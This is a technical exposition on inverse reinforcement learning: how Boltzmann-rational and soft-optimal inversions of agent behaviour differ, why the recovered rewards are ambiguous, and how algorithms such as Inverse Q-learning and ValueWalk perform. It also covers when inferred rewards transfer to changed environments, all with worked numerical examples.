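The penalty at x is (log 2)/β, so it shrinks as β grows. With the same true rewards, the reversal disappears once β passes about 3.5, when the agent chooses L about 65% of the time. The problem is worse in long episodes because the penalties add up. A route through ten states with two tied actions each would carry a total penalty of about 4.5 at β = 1 and γ = 0.9. A planner using the soft reward would therefore end the episode immediately even if the route were worth 4 more under the true reward.

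### When the penalty is only shaping

The mistake does no harm if potential shaping can produce the penalty. That requires a potential Φ, zero at terminal states, with

γE[Φ(s') | s,a] − Φ(s) = −p(s)

for every state and action. Rearranging gives Φ(s) = p(s) + γE[Φ(s') | s,a], so Φ(s) has to be the total discounted penalty from s onwards. Since the equation holds for every action, this total must be the same whatever the agent does. Conversely, if every policy incurs the same total from each state, then setting Φ equal to that total satisfies the equation. The two models therefore give the same reward class exactly when no policy can change the total discounted penalty.

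This is true if actions don't affect the next state, which includes the case where every action ends the episode. It is also true in a process without terminal states where the agent is equally undecided everywhere, because a constant penalty p gives Φ = p/(1 − γ). In the example, the condition fails at s0, where L leads to a later penalty of 0.693 and R to one of 0.008. If the blunder at y had a reward of 0.8 instead of −4, the agent would be as undecided at y as at x, and the penalty would be only shaping.

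### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the mistake

If a policy gives every action positive probability, the wrong model fits it exactly, as the right one does, because each inversion turns the policy into a reward that reproduces it.

So a Boltzmann-rational agent that gets no reward for R can behave identically, in every state of the small environment, to a soft-optimal agent that gets a reward of 0.616 for R. Any set of demonstrations from this environment is equally likely under both descriptions, so collecting more demonstrations or testing predictions on held-out ones won't tell the two agents apart.

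Only some kinds of outside knowledge about the rewards can decide between the two inversions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that narrowing the set of possible rewards can remove every pair of rewards on which a model goes wrong. They also find that common restrictions, such as requiring rewards to be linear in some features of the state, leave most of their results unchanged. Assuming that reward depends only on the state doesn't help here. When u = v, the two inversions differ by p(s), which is the same for every action, so if one gives a state-only reward, the other does too.

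Known rewards are more useful, provided that they outnumber the unknown state values. Suppose the observer knows that both actions at s0 have reward 0 and that action 1 at x has reward 1. These three rewards determine the three unknown state values under either model. The hard-max inversion then gives a reward of 0.8 for action 1 at y, and the soft inversion gives 1.485. Measuring that reward independently would show which model is right, but measuring the other action's reward at x would not, because both models give 1.

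A second environment can also separate the models if the rewards stay the same. Removing action 2 at x leaves the best action there worth 1, so the Boltzmann-rational agent still chooses L with probability 0.545. The soft-optimal agent loses the 0.693 it assigned to having a second action, so its probability of choosing L falls to 0.391. A hundred episodes would usually be enough to tell these probabilities apart, since the standard error of the observed frequency would be about 0.05.

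### Reading one model's data with the other

Skalse and Abate give general conditions under which a wrong model still leads to an acceptable reward. They call a model robust to a kind of data if the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true reward is. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and their stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

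By the stronger standard, the soft-optimal model tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy (their Theorem 59). That weight may vary with the true reward. This doesn't cover the agent in the example, because matching its odds at y would require β = 1, and a soft-optimal agent with that β and the true rewards would choose L more often than the agent does.

They state no theorem about the soft-optimal model for the weaker standard because they found no intuitive way to describe the data it is robust to. However, the true reward makes L optimal at s0 and the inferred reward makes R optimal, so the soft-optimal model is not robust to Boltzmann-rational data by either standard.

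The opposite mistake, applying the hard-max inversion to a soft-optimal agent, can also reverse which choice is better. The Boltzmann-rational model is guaranteed to recover the correct optimal policies only if the agent takes the optimal actions most often (Theorem 56), and a soft-optimal agent may not. Suppose action 1 at y gave a reward of 1.2 instead of 0.8. R would then be the better choice, with a value of 1.08 compared with 0.9 for L. A soft-optimal agent would still choose L about 61% of the time because x has two good actions, so the reward recovered by the hard-max inversion would make L optimal.

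In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate conclude that the soft-optimal model is less robust than the Boltzmann-rational model but more robust than the model in which the agent is always optimal, which tolerates no misspecification at all. This is right as a practical judgement, but the soft-optimal model doesn't tolerate fewer alternatives than the Boltzmann-rational model. By their lemma, a model tolerates exactly those processes that amount to changing the reward in an acceptable way and then applying the model. The soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models have the same acceptable changes and the same reward classes, so the processes they tolerate can be paired one to one. The advantage of the Boltzmann-rational model is that the processes it tolerates are easy to describe and include many plausible kinds of noisy behaviour.

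A yes-or-no standard also treats a tiny error like a huge one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the size of the error, and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The longer paper gives an exact condition for both models. The error is guaranteed to be at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the assumed model could have produced the data with a slightly different reward. For small ε, the two rewards may differ by up to about 2ε times the size of the reward, once the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies are removed.

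A Boltzmann-rational agent with reward r behaves like a soft-optimal agent with reward r − p, where p is the penalty. The error is small when p is small compared with the reward differences that matter, as it is for an agent that almost always strongly favors one action. But the guarantee has to hold for every reward the agent might have, including those that lead it to spread probability over several actions in some states and not in others.

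### An axiomatic case for the soft model

If behaviour in one environment can't distinguish between the models, there may still be a principled reason to prefer one. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the soft Bellman equation from axioms about how an agent should value lotteries and choices. The derivation separates chance, which the environment imposes, from choice, which the agent makes. Applying ordinary expected-utility theory to chance and requiring preferences to stay consistent over time gives a Bellman equation, but leaves the value of a state with several actions undetermined.

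Four conditions on choice then fill the gap, for agents with at least three actions:

- The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values. Pitis calls this Policy IIA, after the older principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- An action's probability depends only on how much value the state would lose if that action were removed (Value IIA).
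- Better actions have strictly higher probabilities.
- Raising an action's Q-value never lowers the value of the state.

Policy IIA and the preference for better actions are enough to produce the softmax. Since ratios of probabilities must multiply consistently across three actions, the function that turns a difference in Q-values into a ratio has to be an exponential. Value IIA does the rest. The value of a set of actions can't depend on the order in which they are added to it, and with three actions this leaves only one possible relation between an action's probability and the value lost by removing it:

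π(a|s) = 1 − exp(−β × value lost).

Adding up the actions one at a time then gives the log-sum-exp. At x, for example, each action has probability 1/2, so removing one must lower the value there by log 2, or 0.693.

A Boltzmann-rational agent satisfies every one of these conditions except Value IIA. It uses the softmax, it favours better actions, and the maximum never falls when a Q-value rises. But removing R from s0 doesn't change the value of s0, and removing the blunder from y doesn't change the value of y, even though the agent takes R 45% of the time and the blunder less than 1% of the time. Pitis rules out the ordinary Bellman equation only in combination with a greedy policy, which gives all inferior actions the same probability of zero. That objection doesn't apply to an agent that plans with the maximum and chooses with the softmax. The case against the hard-max model therefore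 rests entirely on Value IIA, which Pitis calls "a strong assumption" that much of the argument depends on.

A defender of the hard-max model can reject that assumption by arguing that errors aren't options worth having. Removing action 2 from y would raise the agent's average return there from 0.761 to 0.8, but it would lower the soft value of y from 0.808 to 0.8. If the agent takes action 2 only by mistake, it seems odd to assign y a lower value because the agent can no longer make that mistake.

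Duplicate actions cause a similar problem. Adding eight duplicate actions at x would raise x's soft value from 1.693 to 3.303 and make L much more attractive, while a Boltzmann-rational agent's choice at s0 would stay the same. Pitis accepts that independence of irrelevant alternatives fails for near-duplicates, and gives the example of a language model choosing among ten paraphrases of one response and a single different response, all equally good. The softmax gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability. The hard-max model uses the same softmax, so it has this distortion too, but it doesn't carry the distortion back into the values of earlier states.

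The defence also has a weakness, because a Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes that it doesn't expect to make. This is plausible for some agents, but it is hardly a standard of good reasoning.

But Pitis offers the axioms as rules for how an agent ought to choose, whereas inverse reinforcement learning needs a description of how the observed agent does choose. The paper also assumes that being able to choose is valuable, and it treats the choice between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations as a design decision about whether the agent values that ability. An observer can't make that decision for the agent. If the variation in the agent's choices reflects passing preferences, as in the economists' model with random shocks, then having two good actions at x is worth more than having one, and the observer should use the soft inversion. If the variation is error that the agent doesn't foresee,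 the penalty is an artefact and the observer should use the hard-max inversion.

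## Algorithms that perform the inversion from demonstrations

An observer with good estimates of the action and transition probabilities could apply the hard-max inversion directly and choose v by hand. Inverse Action-value Iteration recovers rewards from the same class, but a linear solver chooses v, so the choice is easy to miss.

### Solving one state at a time

Gabriel Kalweit, Maria Huegle and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1. For each state and action, it first calculates the log-probability minus the discounted value of the next state:

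η(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ E[V*(s')].

The reward is r(s,a) = η(s,a) + c(s), where c(s) is the unknown constant left over from undoing the softmax. To get rid of c(s), the algorithm compares each action with the average of the others. In a state with n actions,

r(s,a) = η(s,a) + (1/(n−1)) Σ_{b≠a} [r(s,b) − η(s,b)].

Writing this out for every action gives n linear equations for the n rewards in the state.

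Calculating η requires the values of later states, so the algorithm works backwards. It starts with the last decisions in an episode, where η is the log-probability, and solves for the rewards there. Adding the discounted future value to each reward gives the Q-values, and the largest Q-value in a state is that state's value, which the algorithm uses to calculate η for the states before it. If the environment has loops, there is no last decision to start from, so the algorithm sweeps through all the states repeatedly until the rewards converge.

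At y in the example, η is −0.008 for action 1 and −4.808 for action 2, the blunder. The two equations are r(y,1) − r(y,2) = 4.8 and r(y,2) − r(y,1) = −4.8, which are equivalent. With n actions, each equation requires r − η for one action to equal the average of r − η over the others. All n equations hold only if r − η is the same for every action, so they fix the n − 1 differences between rewards but not their overall level.

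The appendix to *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* proves that the system has rank n − 1 and always has a solution, which "a solver such as least-squares" can find. But a solvable system with n unknowns and rank n − 1 has infinitely many solutions, so the recovered reward depends on the choice of solver.

### The reward that least squares picks

When a system has many solutions, standard least-squares routines return the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Here, that makes the rewards in each state average to zero. At y the rewards are 2.4 and −2.4, and at x both are 0, so the optimal values are 2.4 and 0. One step earlier, η is −0.607 for L and −0.787 − 0.9 × 2.4 = −2.947 for R. The solver splits the difference of 2.34 equally:

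| State | Action | True expected reward | Minimum-norm reward | Resulting Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | L | 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| s0 | R | 0 | −1.17 | 0.99 |
| x | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| y | 2 | −4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

The Q-values at s0 are still 0.18 apart and those at y still 4.8 apart, so the policy is exactly right. But the rewards are wrong, because the algorithm gives one of L and R a bonus and the other a penalty when their true rewards are equal.

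The example therefore contradicts the paper's claim to recover the true reward, though the paper also describes the result as a matching reward function, which is accurate. Knowing the rewards in terminal states beforehand, which one reviewer of *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* thought was necessary, wouldn't be enough to recover the true reward either. Given the correct rewards at x and y, the solver would return 0 for both actions at s0, which is correct only because their true rewards average zero in this example. If L and R both had a reward of 5, it would still return 0.

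The minimum-norm reward does have a meaning, though the paper doesn't mention it. Suppose an agent chose every action uniformly at random, and let V_u(s) be its expected return from state s under the true reward. Shaping the true reward with V_u as the potential gives

r(s,a) + γE[V_u(s')] − V_u(s),

which averages to zero over the actions in each state. Only one reward in the class does this, so it is the one that the solver finds. It measures how much better it is to take an action once and then act randomly than to act randomly from the start. At y, random choice earns −1.6 on average, so action 1 is better by 2.4.

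A second reviewer asked whether the repeated sweeps were guaranteed to converge. With the minimum-norm solver they are, because each sweep replaces v(s) with

log max_b π(b|s) − (average of log π(b|s) over b) + γ × (average of E[v(s')] over actions).

Averaging and then multiplying by γ shrinks any error in v, so the sweeps converge to a single answer. This is the weighted-average anchor with equal weights and an assumed average reward of zero. An observer who knows the true average reward in each state can add it to that state's rewards before moving back to earlier states. In the example, the averages are −1.6 at y, 1 at x and 0 at s0, and adding them gives all six true rewards.

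### Learning from individual transitions

Inverse Q-learning is a version that needs no transition model. It estimates the action probabilities by counting, which introduces sampling error. It keeps tables of rewards, Q-values and a running average of the discounted value of the next state. After each observed transition, it moves the reward for the action just taken a small step towards the value that the linear equation gives, then updates that action's Q-value by ordinary Q-learning.

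The overall level of the rewards now depends on where they start and how often the agent takes each action. At y, each step updates only the reward for the chosen action, and the agent chooses action 1 more than 99% of the time, so that reward accounts for nearly all of the change. If both rewards start at zero and the action probabilities are exact, they end up on average at 4.76 for action 1 and −0.04 for the blunder. The difference, 4.8, is correct, but the blunder appears to carry almost no penalty, and the reward for action 1 is about six times its true value.

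Deep Inverse Q-learning replaces the tables with neural networks and the counts with a classifier, so it can handle continuous states. Another variant learns a second Q-function from the inferred reward and takes the maximum only over actions that satisfy given constraints. This lets an imitator follow a rule that the demonstrator ignored.

### A maximum in the wrong place

The formula for η above differs from the printed one. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* puts the maximum outside the average over next states:

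γ max_a' E[Q*(s',a')] instead of γ E[max_a' Q*(s',a')].

The printed formula describes an agent that must choose its next action before knowing which state it will be in. In a deterministic environment there is only one possible next state, so the two formulas give the same result. They also give the same result in the small environment, where the only random transition leads to terminal states.

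Adding a third action M at s0 shows the difference. M gives no reward and leads to y or z with equal probability, where z is a copy of y with the names of the two actions swapped. The agent can see which state it has reached before choosing, so M is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the same as R. Under the printed formula, each action name is good in one state and very bad in the other, with an average of −1.6, which makes M worth −1.44. To account for the agent choosing M as often as R, the inversion would give M an extra reward of 2.16. A planner that used this reward with the correct Bellman equation would then choose M 8.7 times as often as R. Swapping the names back at z would remove the error without otherwise changing the environment.

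The paper's pseudocode for Inverse Q-learning avoids the problem by taking the maximum at each observed next state before averaging over observations. The paper has no pseudocode for Inverse Action-value Iteration, and a reviewer noted that the supplement came without source code. The GitHub repository *Inverse Q-learning*, by haozhu10015, implements both algorithms. Before applying this or any other implementation to an environment with random transitions, it is worth checking the order of the two operations. A close match to the demonstrated policy does not show that the order is correct, because the algorithm's own Q-values equal log π plus a constant with either formula.

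### The Objectworld and driving experiments

The 2020 experiments compared the new algorithms with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which must solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. The main test was Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid with 50 coloured objects placed at random. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The reward is positive near objects of both of two particular colours, negative near objects of only the first colour, and zero elsewhere.

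The demonstrations contained 1.7 million transitions, with action frequencies that matched a true Boltzmann-rational policy. The measure of error was the expected value difference, which is how much true reward the learned policy loses compared with the demonstrator's. The averages over five training runs were:

| Method | Expected value difference | Runtime (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Action-value Iteration | 0.09 | 0.03 |
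| Inverse Q-learning | 1.47 | 0.35 |
| Maximum entropy | 11.58 | 8.08 |
| Maximum entropy, one planning step per update | 4.33 | 12.2 |

The difference in runtime is easy to believe, since the new algorithm never searches over rewards. The difference in error is less impressive because, as a reviewer pointed out, the data came from exactly the kind of agent that the new algorithms assume. The maximum-entropy baseline was also limited to rewards linear in the features, while the new algorithms could fit a separate value for each of the 5,120 state-action pairs.

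When the demonstrator always took the best action, both new algorithms had errors of 0.22, while the two baselines had errors of 2.8 or more. A deterministic demonstrator gives most actions a probability of zero, so the algorithms replace zero with a small number, and that number determines the size of the inferred losses.

The advantage also depended on having plenty of data. A neural-network version of maximum entropy generalised very well between 8 and 256 trajectories, and the new algorithms overtook it only above 256. With a table, data from one state can't be used to estimate action probabilities in another. Deep Inverse Q-learning could in principle share information between states, but in this test it received the true action probabilities, so its results leave out estimating them, which is the hardest part of learning from a few demonstrations.

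None of these tests could show whether the algorithm had found the true reward, because the expected value difference depends only on the policy. Every reward in the class gives the same policy, so a perfect inversion would score zero whichever of them it returned.

The driving experiment used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The demonstrator was a trained agent that chose when to change lanes on a three-lane highway and was not required to keep right. The constrained version of Deep Inverse Q-learning learned from 50,000 of its decisions, but had to follow the German rule that drivers move right when there is a gap of at least 20 seconds. In 260 test scenarios with 30 to 90 vehicles, it never broke the rule and drove only slightly slower than the demonstrator. It still performed well when trained on 1,000 decisions, about half an hour of driving.

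A comparison agent trained on the true reward, with the same constraints and number of iterations, did much worse. The paper takes this as a sign that the learned reward makes training faster, and suggests a link with successor features, which represent the states an agent will visit later. Potential shaping offers a simpler explanation. If the reward for a good lane change is given immediately, instead of several seconds later when the car speeds up, the learner has less planning to do. If this explanation is right, the faster training is evidence that the learned reward differed from the true one.

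### Rewards inferred from rats

In *NeuRL*, Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues (2022) applied Inverse Action-value Iteration to rats' behaviour and then tried to predict that behaviour from the rats' brain activity. A rat had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds, until it felt a vibration on its paw, and then let go within 0.6 seconds to get sugar water. The model divided time into 0.2-second steps, each with two possible actions, stay or release, and its transitions were deterministic. The misplaced maximum also appears in this paper but has no effect here.

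The inferred reward reproduced each rat's distribution of release times exactly. The paper presents this as verifying the reward, but the match is guaranteed for any behaviour that includes both actions at every step, so it isn't evidence that rats are Boltzmann-rational.

The next stage is a real test. Kalweit and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the inferred reward from the activity of about 30 neurons, planned with the predicted reward, and compared the planned release time with the actual one in trials held out from training. There were 104 trials from one rat and 184 from the other:

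| Method | Rat 1, exact time step | Rat 2, exact time step | Rat 1, within two steps | Rat 2, within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRL | 36% | 44% | 59% | 70% |
| Neural-network classifier | 21% | 34% | 37% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 15% | 33% | 29% | 47% |
| Random | 4% | 12% | 29% | 46% |

Using a reward as an intermediate step seems to help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only two animals and the standard deviations between test sets were around 10 percentage points. It is also unclear what the network learned to predict. With two actions, a minimum-norm solver gives staying and releasing equal and opposite rewards at every time step. A different solver would give the network different targets for the same behaviour and could change which neurons appear to track reward.

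*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) extends Inverse Q-learning to animals that alternate between several goals. Each goal has its own reward function, and a Markov chain describes how the animal switches between goals.

### Searching over candidate rewards

Inverse Action-value Iteration returns one reward, with no indication of how many others fit the demonstrations. Bayesian methods start with a prior probability distribution over rewards and use the observed actions to update it. The updated distribution is called the posterior.

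PolicyWalk, the algorithm in Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper, samples rewards from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates a long chain of candidates where each appears in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step, PolicyWalk proposes a neighbour of the current reward on a grid of possible rewards, computes the neighbour's optimal Q-values, and uses them to decide whether to move there.

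Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also plan for each candidate, but look for a single reward that makes the observed actions as likely as possible. They follow the gradient of the likelihood from several random starting points, because the search can get stuck at a local maximum. Since the ordinary maximum has no gradient at a tie, they replace it with one of two smooth approximations. One is the log-sum-exp, (1/κ) log Σ_b exp(κQ(s,b)), where κ controls how close it is to the maximum. Because κ is separate from β, the method can represent a soft-optimal agent by setting κ = β, or approach a Boltzmann-rational one by making κ very large.

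The other approximation is the p-norm, (Σ_b Q(s,b)^κ)^(1/κ), which requires positive Q-values. It lacks the shift property that the general lemma relies on. With κ = 10, adding 10 to both Q-values at x would raise the p-norm by 10.7 rather than 10. Potential shaping can therefore change behaviour, and the likelihood can be higher for one member of the reward class than for another purely because of the approximation. The log-sum-exp doesn't have this problem. Li and colleagues used a linear reward and report accuracy comparable to that of a leading method of the time, which used a non-linear one.

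### ValueWalk

Bajgar and colleagues avoid planning by making the chain move through Q-values. At each step, their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a whole table of Q-values and calculates the reward from it:

R = (I − γP)Q.

This is the rearranged Bellman equation in matrix form. Q and R are lists with one entry for each state-action pair, and each row of P gives the probabilities of the next state and action, assuming that the agent takes the best action in the next state. The algorithm then scores the reward against the prior and the Q-values against the demonstrations, and accepts or rejects the reward and Q-values together.

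The score needs a correction because the prior applies to rewards but the chain moves through Q-values. If a state has one action, which always leads back to the same state, and γ = 0.9, its Q-value is ten times its reward. A reward prior with a standard deviation of 10 then gives the Q-value a standard deviation of 100 and a density a tenth as high. In general, the reward prior's density has to be multiplied by the determinant of I − γP, which is 0.1 in this example. The small environment has no loops, so its determinant is 1. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting the correction made no significant difference to their samples.

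ValueWalk uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose distant candidates that still have a good chance of acceptance. To get a smooth gradient, it replaces the best next Q-value with a softmax-weighted average of the next Q-values. Unlike the log-sum-exp, this average equals the maximum when all the Q-values are equal and is too low otherwise. With two actions and inverse temperature κ, the error is at most about 0.28/κ. If κ were 1 in the example, the value of y would be 0.761 instead of 0.8, and the true Q-values would imply a reward of 0.035 for R instead of 0.

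The softmax also makes P change continuously with the Q-values, so the determinant of I − γP is no longer the exact correction. Both errors are small when κ is large, except that the determinant can still be wrong near a tie.

The posterior shows how uncertain the rewards remain after the behaviour is observed. Suppose the six rewards in the example have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. With unlimited demonstrations, the likelihood would determine the advantages, and the prior alone would determine the free function v. The posterior means would be 0.83 and −0.83 at s0, 0.37 for both actions at x, and 2.03 and −2.77 at y. These differ from the minimum-norm rewards because the prior favours small rewards over the whole environment, not in each state separately. They also differ from the true rewards, but the posterior standard deviation for the reward at x would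 be about 6.5, so the true value of 1 would still be plausible.

### How ValueWalk compared with PolicyWalk and AVRIL

The first test used a 3 × 3 grid in which the top right corner ended the episode with a reward of 10 and the top centre square had a reward of −30. From 50 demonstration steps, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced posteriors with no statistically significant differences. The researchers then measured the time to generate one effective sample, which allows for the fact that successive members of a chain are similar. To separate the benefit of moving through Q-values from that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, they also gave PolicyWalk the better sampler:

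| Method | 9 states (seconds) | 36 states (seconds) | 144 states (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. The better sampler contributed a factor of about 13, and avoiding planning contributed a further factor of about 24.

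The posterior for the goal's reward included both positive and mildly negative values. An agent might go to the goal because its reward is high, or because ending the episode there avoids negative rewards elsewhere. In the samples, the goal's reward was negative only when other states also had negative rewards.

AVRIL, which Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar introduced in 2021, is faster because it doesn't sample. It fits a normal distribution to the reward while a second neural network learns a single estimate of the Q-function. On the small grid, its distributions were about a quarter as wide as ValueWalk's and gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to the single Q-function, which seems right. One set of Q-values has one v, so AVRIL discards the uncertainty about v, which more demonstrations can't remove.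 It also failed to give the obstacle a lower reward than most other squares, because the demonstrator never went there and AVRIL doesn't use the transition probabilities. A version that used them fixed this.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a neural network that outputs Q-values. The 2024 experiments used three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Each method learned from 1 to 15 demonstration trajectories. ValueWalk and AVRIL both came close to the demonstrator's performance with 15 trajectories, but ValueWalk needed fewer to do so. On the landing task with very few demonstrations, AVRIL gave the demonstrator's actions an average log-probability of about −10 (a probability of about 1 in 20,000), even though the task has only four actions.

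ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. It also used much smaller networks, with 8 to 48 hidden units compared with AVRIL's 128. The imitator chose the action with the highest median Q-value across the samples and never used the inferred rewards, so results on these tasks are weak evidence of how good the rewards were.

### Newer methods

Two methods from 2025 also avoid planning for each candidate reward, but both concern soft-optimal agents. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* learns Q-values by gradient descent. Its method is guaranteed to reach the global optimum and doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities or the form of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* estimates the action probabilities with a classifier and then finds the state values by regression.

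The second approach would be easy to adapt to a Boltzmann-rational agent. The observer would train the same classifier, convert its log-probabilities to advantages, and fit v to the anchor equation using the transitions in which the agent took the anchor action. That equation is linear and contains no maximum over next actions, so the observer can't misplace one. The observer must also state the anchor rewards explicitly, whereas in Inverse Action-value Iteration the solver determines the level.

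## What the recovered reward can be used for when the environment changes

An observer who plans in the environment where the agent acted can use any reward in the class. All of them rank every policy in the same order there, so Skalse and Abate call the remaining ambiguity unproblematic for this purpose (Corollary 48). But people often want to use the reward in a different environment. A robot's designers may learn a reward in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's. Economists want to predict how people will act after a policy change, and Cao and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the specific reward people face, since a reward that reproduces their old behaviour may predict the wrong response.

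### The v = 0 reward always gives the old behaviour

Setting v = 0 everywhere makes the reward equal to the optimal advantage A*(s,a). Suppose we keep this reward but change the transition probabilities and the discount factor in any way. Write γ' for the new discount factor and E' for averages under the new probabilities. If every state still had an optimal value of zero, the Q-values would be

A*(s,a) + γ' E'[0] = A*(s,a).

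The largest advantage in each state is zero, so the largest Q-value is zero too, as we supposed. A value of zero everywhere therefore solves the new Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution. The Q-values equal A* in every environment, so the best actions are the ones the original agent took most often. A Boltzmann-rational planner with the same β would choose actions with the same probabilities as the agent.

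Planning with the v = 0 reward is therefore just imitation. To see how this goes wrong, swap the destinations of L and R in the example, so that L leads to y and R leads to x. Both actions still have a reward of 0, so R is now the better choice:

| Reward used for planning | Q-value of L after the swap | Q-value of R after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| v = 0 everywhere | 0 | −0.18 |
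| Wrong anchor at y | 0 | 1.62 |

With the v = 0 reward, the planner still chooses L and loses 0.18. The reward from the wrong anchor leads to the right choice, but only by luck, and it makes the difference nine times too large.

We can calculate the error for any reward in the class. Suppose that the recovered reward is the true one plus γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). In the new environment, harmless shaping would add γ'E'[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) instead. The difference is an unintended bonus for each action:

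γE[Φ(s')] − γ'E'[Φ(s')].

For the v = 0 reward, Φ is the true optimal value, which is 1 at x and 0.8 at y. After the swap, L gets a bonus of 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18 and R gets −0.18. These bonuses make L look better than R by 0.18, although R is actually better by 0.18. If the observer has the right state values, for instance from correct anchors, Φ and the bonuses are zero.

Potential shaping in its original form doesn't cause this problem. The term γΦ(s') depends on the state that the agent actually reaches, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor is the same. The recovered reward instead contains the average of that term under the old probabilities. The penalty of 0.18 is attached to action R, so it stays there after the swap. If it were attached to arriving at y, it would move from R to L, and the planner would correctly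 choose R.

### New transition probabilities

So far the true reward has depended only on the state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, even knowing every expected reward r(s,a) may not help. In the original environment L never leads to y, so the observer has no evidence about R(s0,L,y), which is the reward that matters after the swap.

Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 4.2 that much smaller changes cause the same problem. For any reward R1 and any two transition functions, successor-state redistribution under the first function can turn R1 into a reward with any chosen expected rewards under the second, for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ. The new reward gives the same behaviour as R1 in the first environment, so no demonstrations from that environment can rule it out.

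The proof needs two linear equations for each affected state and action, one to keep the old average and one to set the new average to the chosen number. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions both sum to one, so they are never multiples of each other.

Suppose the chances of reaching t1 and t2 after the blunder at y change from 1/2 each to 0.6 and 0.4. Rewards of 66 in t1 and −74 in t2 average −4 under the old probabilities but 10 under the new ones, so a planner with this reward would now choose the blunder.

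Skalse and Abate extend the result to optimal policies and to rankings. If the transition functions differ by any amount for even one state and action, every reward class contains two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders in the new environment (Theorem 53).

These worst cases require extreme rewards, though. If the probabilities had changed only to 0.51 and 0.49, the rewards would have had to be 696 and −704 to make the blunder worth 10. If no single reward is larger than M in size, an action's expected reward can change by at most M times the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. With a limit of 10 and the change to 0.6 and 0.4, the blunder would be worth at most −2, which is still worse than the alternative. Skalse and Abate likewise note that better guarantees may be possible if the true reward is probably simple or sparse and the learning method prefers such rewards.

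If rewards depend only on the state and action, Theorem 4.2 does not apply, and changing the probabilities of t1 and t2 has no effect. But the swap shows that shaping can still cause a wrong choice when an action starts to lead to a state with a different value.

### A different discount factor

Changing the discount factor can lead a planner that uses the recovered reward to the wrong action, even if the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose the recovered reward gives 1.8 for R, then −1.2 for action 1 at y and −6 for the blunder, and matches the true reward elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, R is worth 1.8 − 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.72, which is correct. With γ = 0.8, R is worth 0.84 and L only 0.8, so the planner switches to R. Under the true reward, L would still be better, at 0.8 against 0.64 for R. The planner switches because the recovered reward gives R a large immediate reward followed by a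 penalty, and heavier discounting shrinks the penalty.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any two different discount factors, unless actions never affect the next state (Theorems 54 and 55). Again, a smaller change requires more extreme rewards. With γ = 0.89 instead of 0.8, the choice would reverse only if the errors in the state values at x and y differed by more than 17.8.

The observer may also be wrong about the discount factor the agent used. Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They show that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one (Theorem 74). This holds whichever discount factor the planner uses later, because it must differ from either the agent's or the one the observer assumed. If it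 differs from the agent's, two true rewards can produce the same behaviour but rank policies in opposite orders for the planner. The observer infers the same reward in both cases, so the error is at least 0.5 in one of them. If it differs from the one the observer assumed, the observer's own reward class contains two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders for the planner.

The same limit applies to a wrongly assumed transition function (Theorem 73). Suppose an observer thinks L leads to y and R to x, but the reverse is true. With correct anchors for L and for action 1 at x and y, the inferred reward for R is 0.72 − 0.18 − 0.9 = −0.36 instead of 0.

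However, if the observer also plans with the same wrong assumption, the two errors cancel. The inferred reward reproduces the agent's advantages under the assumed dynamics, so the observer picks L, which is the best choice. The mistake matters only if the assumption changes for inference or planning but not both, or if the environment changes. If L and R actually swapped destinations, this observer would still choose L and lose 0.18.

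Correct anchors also limit how much small mistakes change the inferred reward in this environment. For example, if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the inferred reward for R is −0.02 instead of 0.

### Agents that don't discount exponentially

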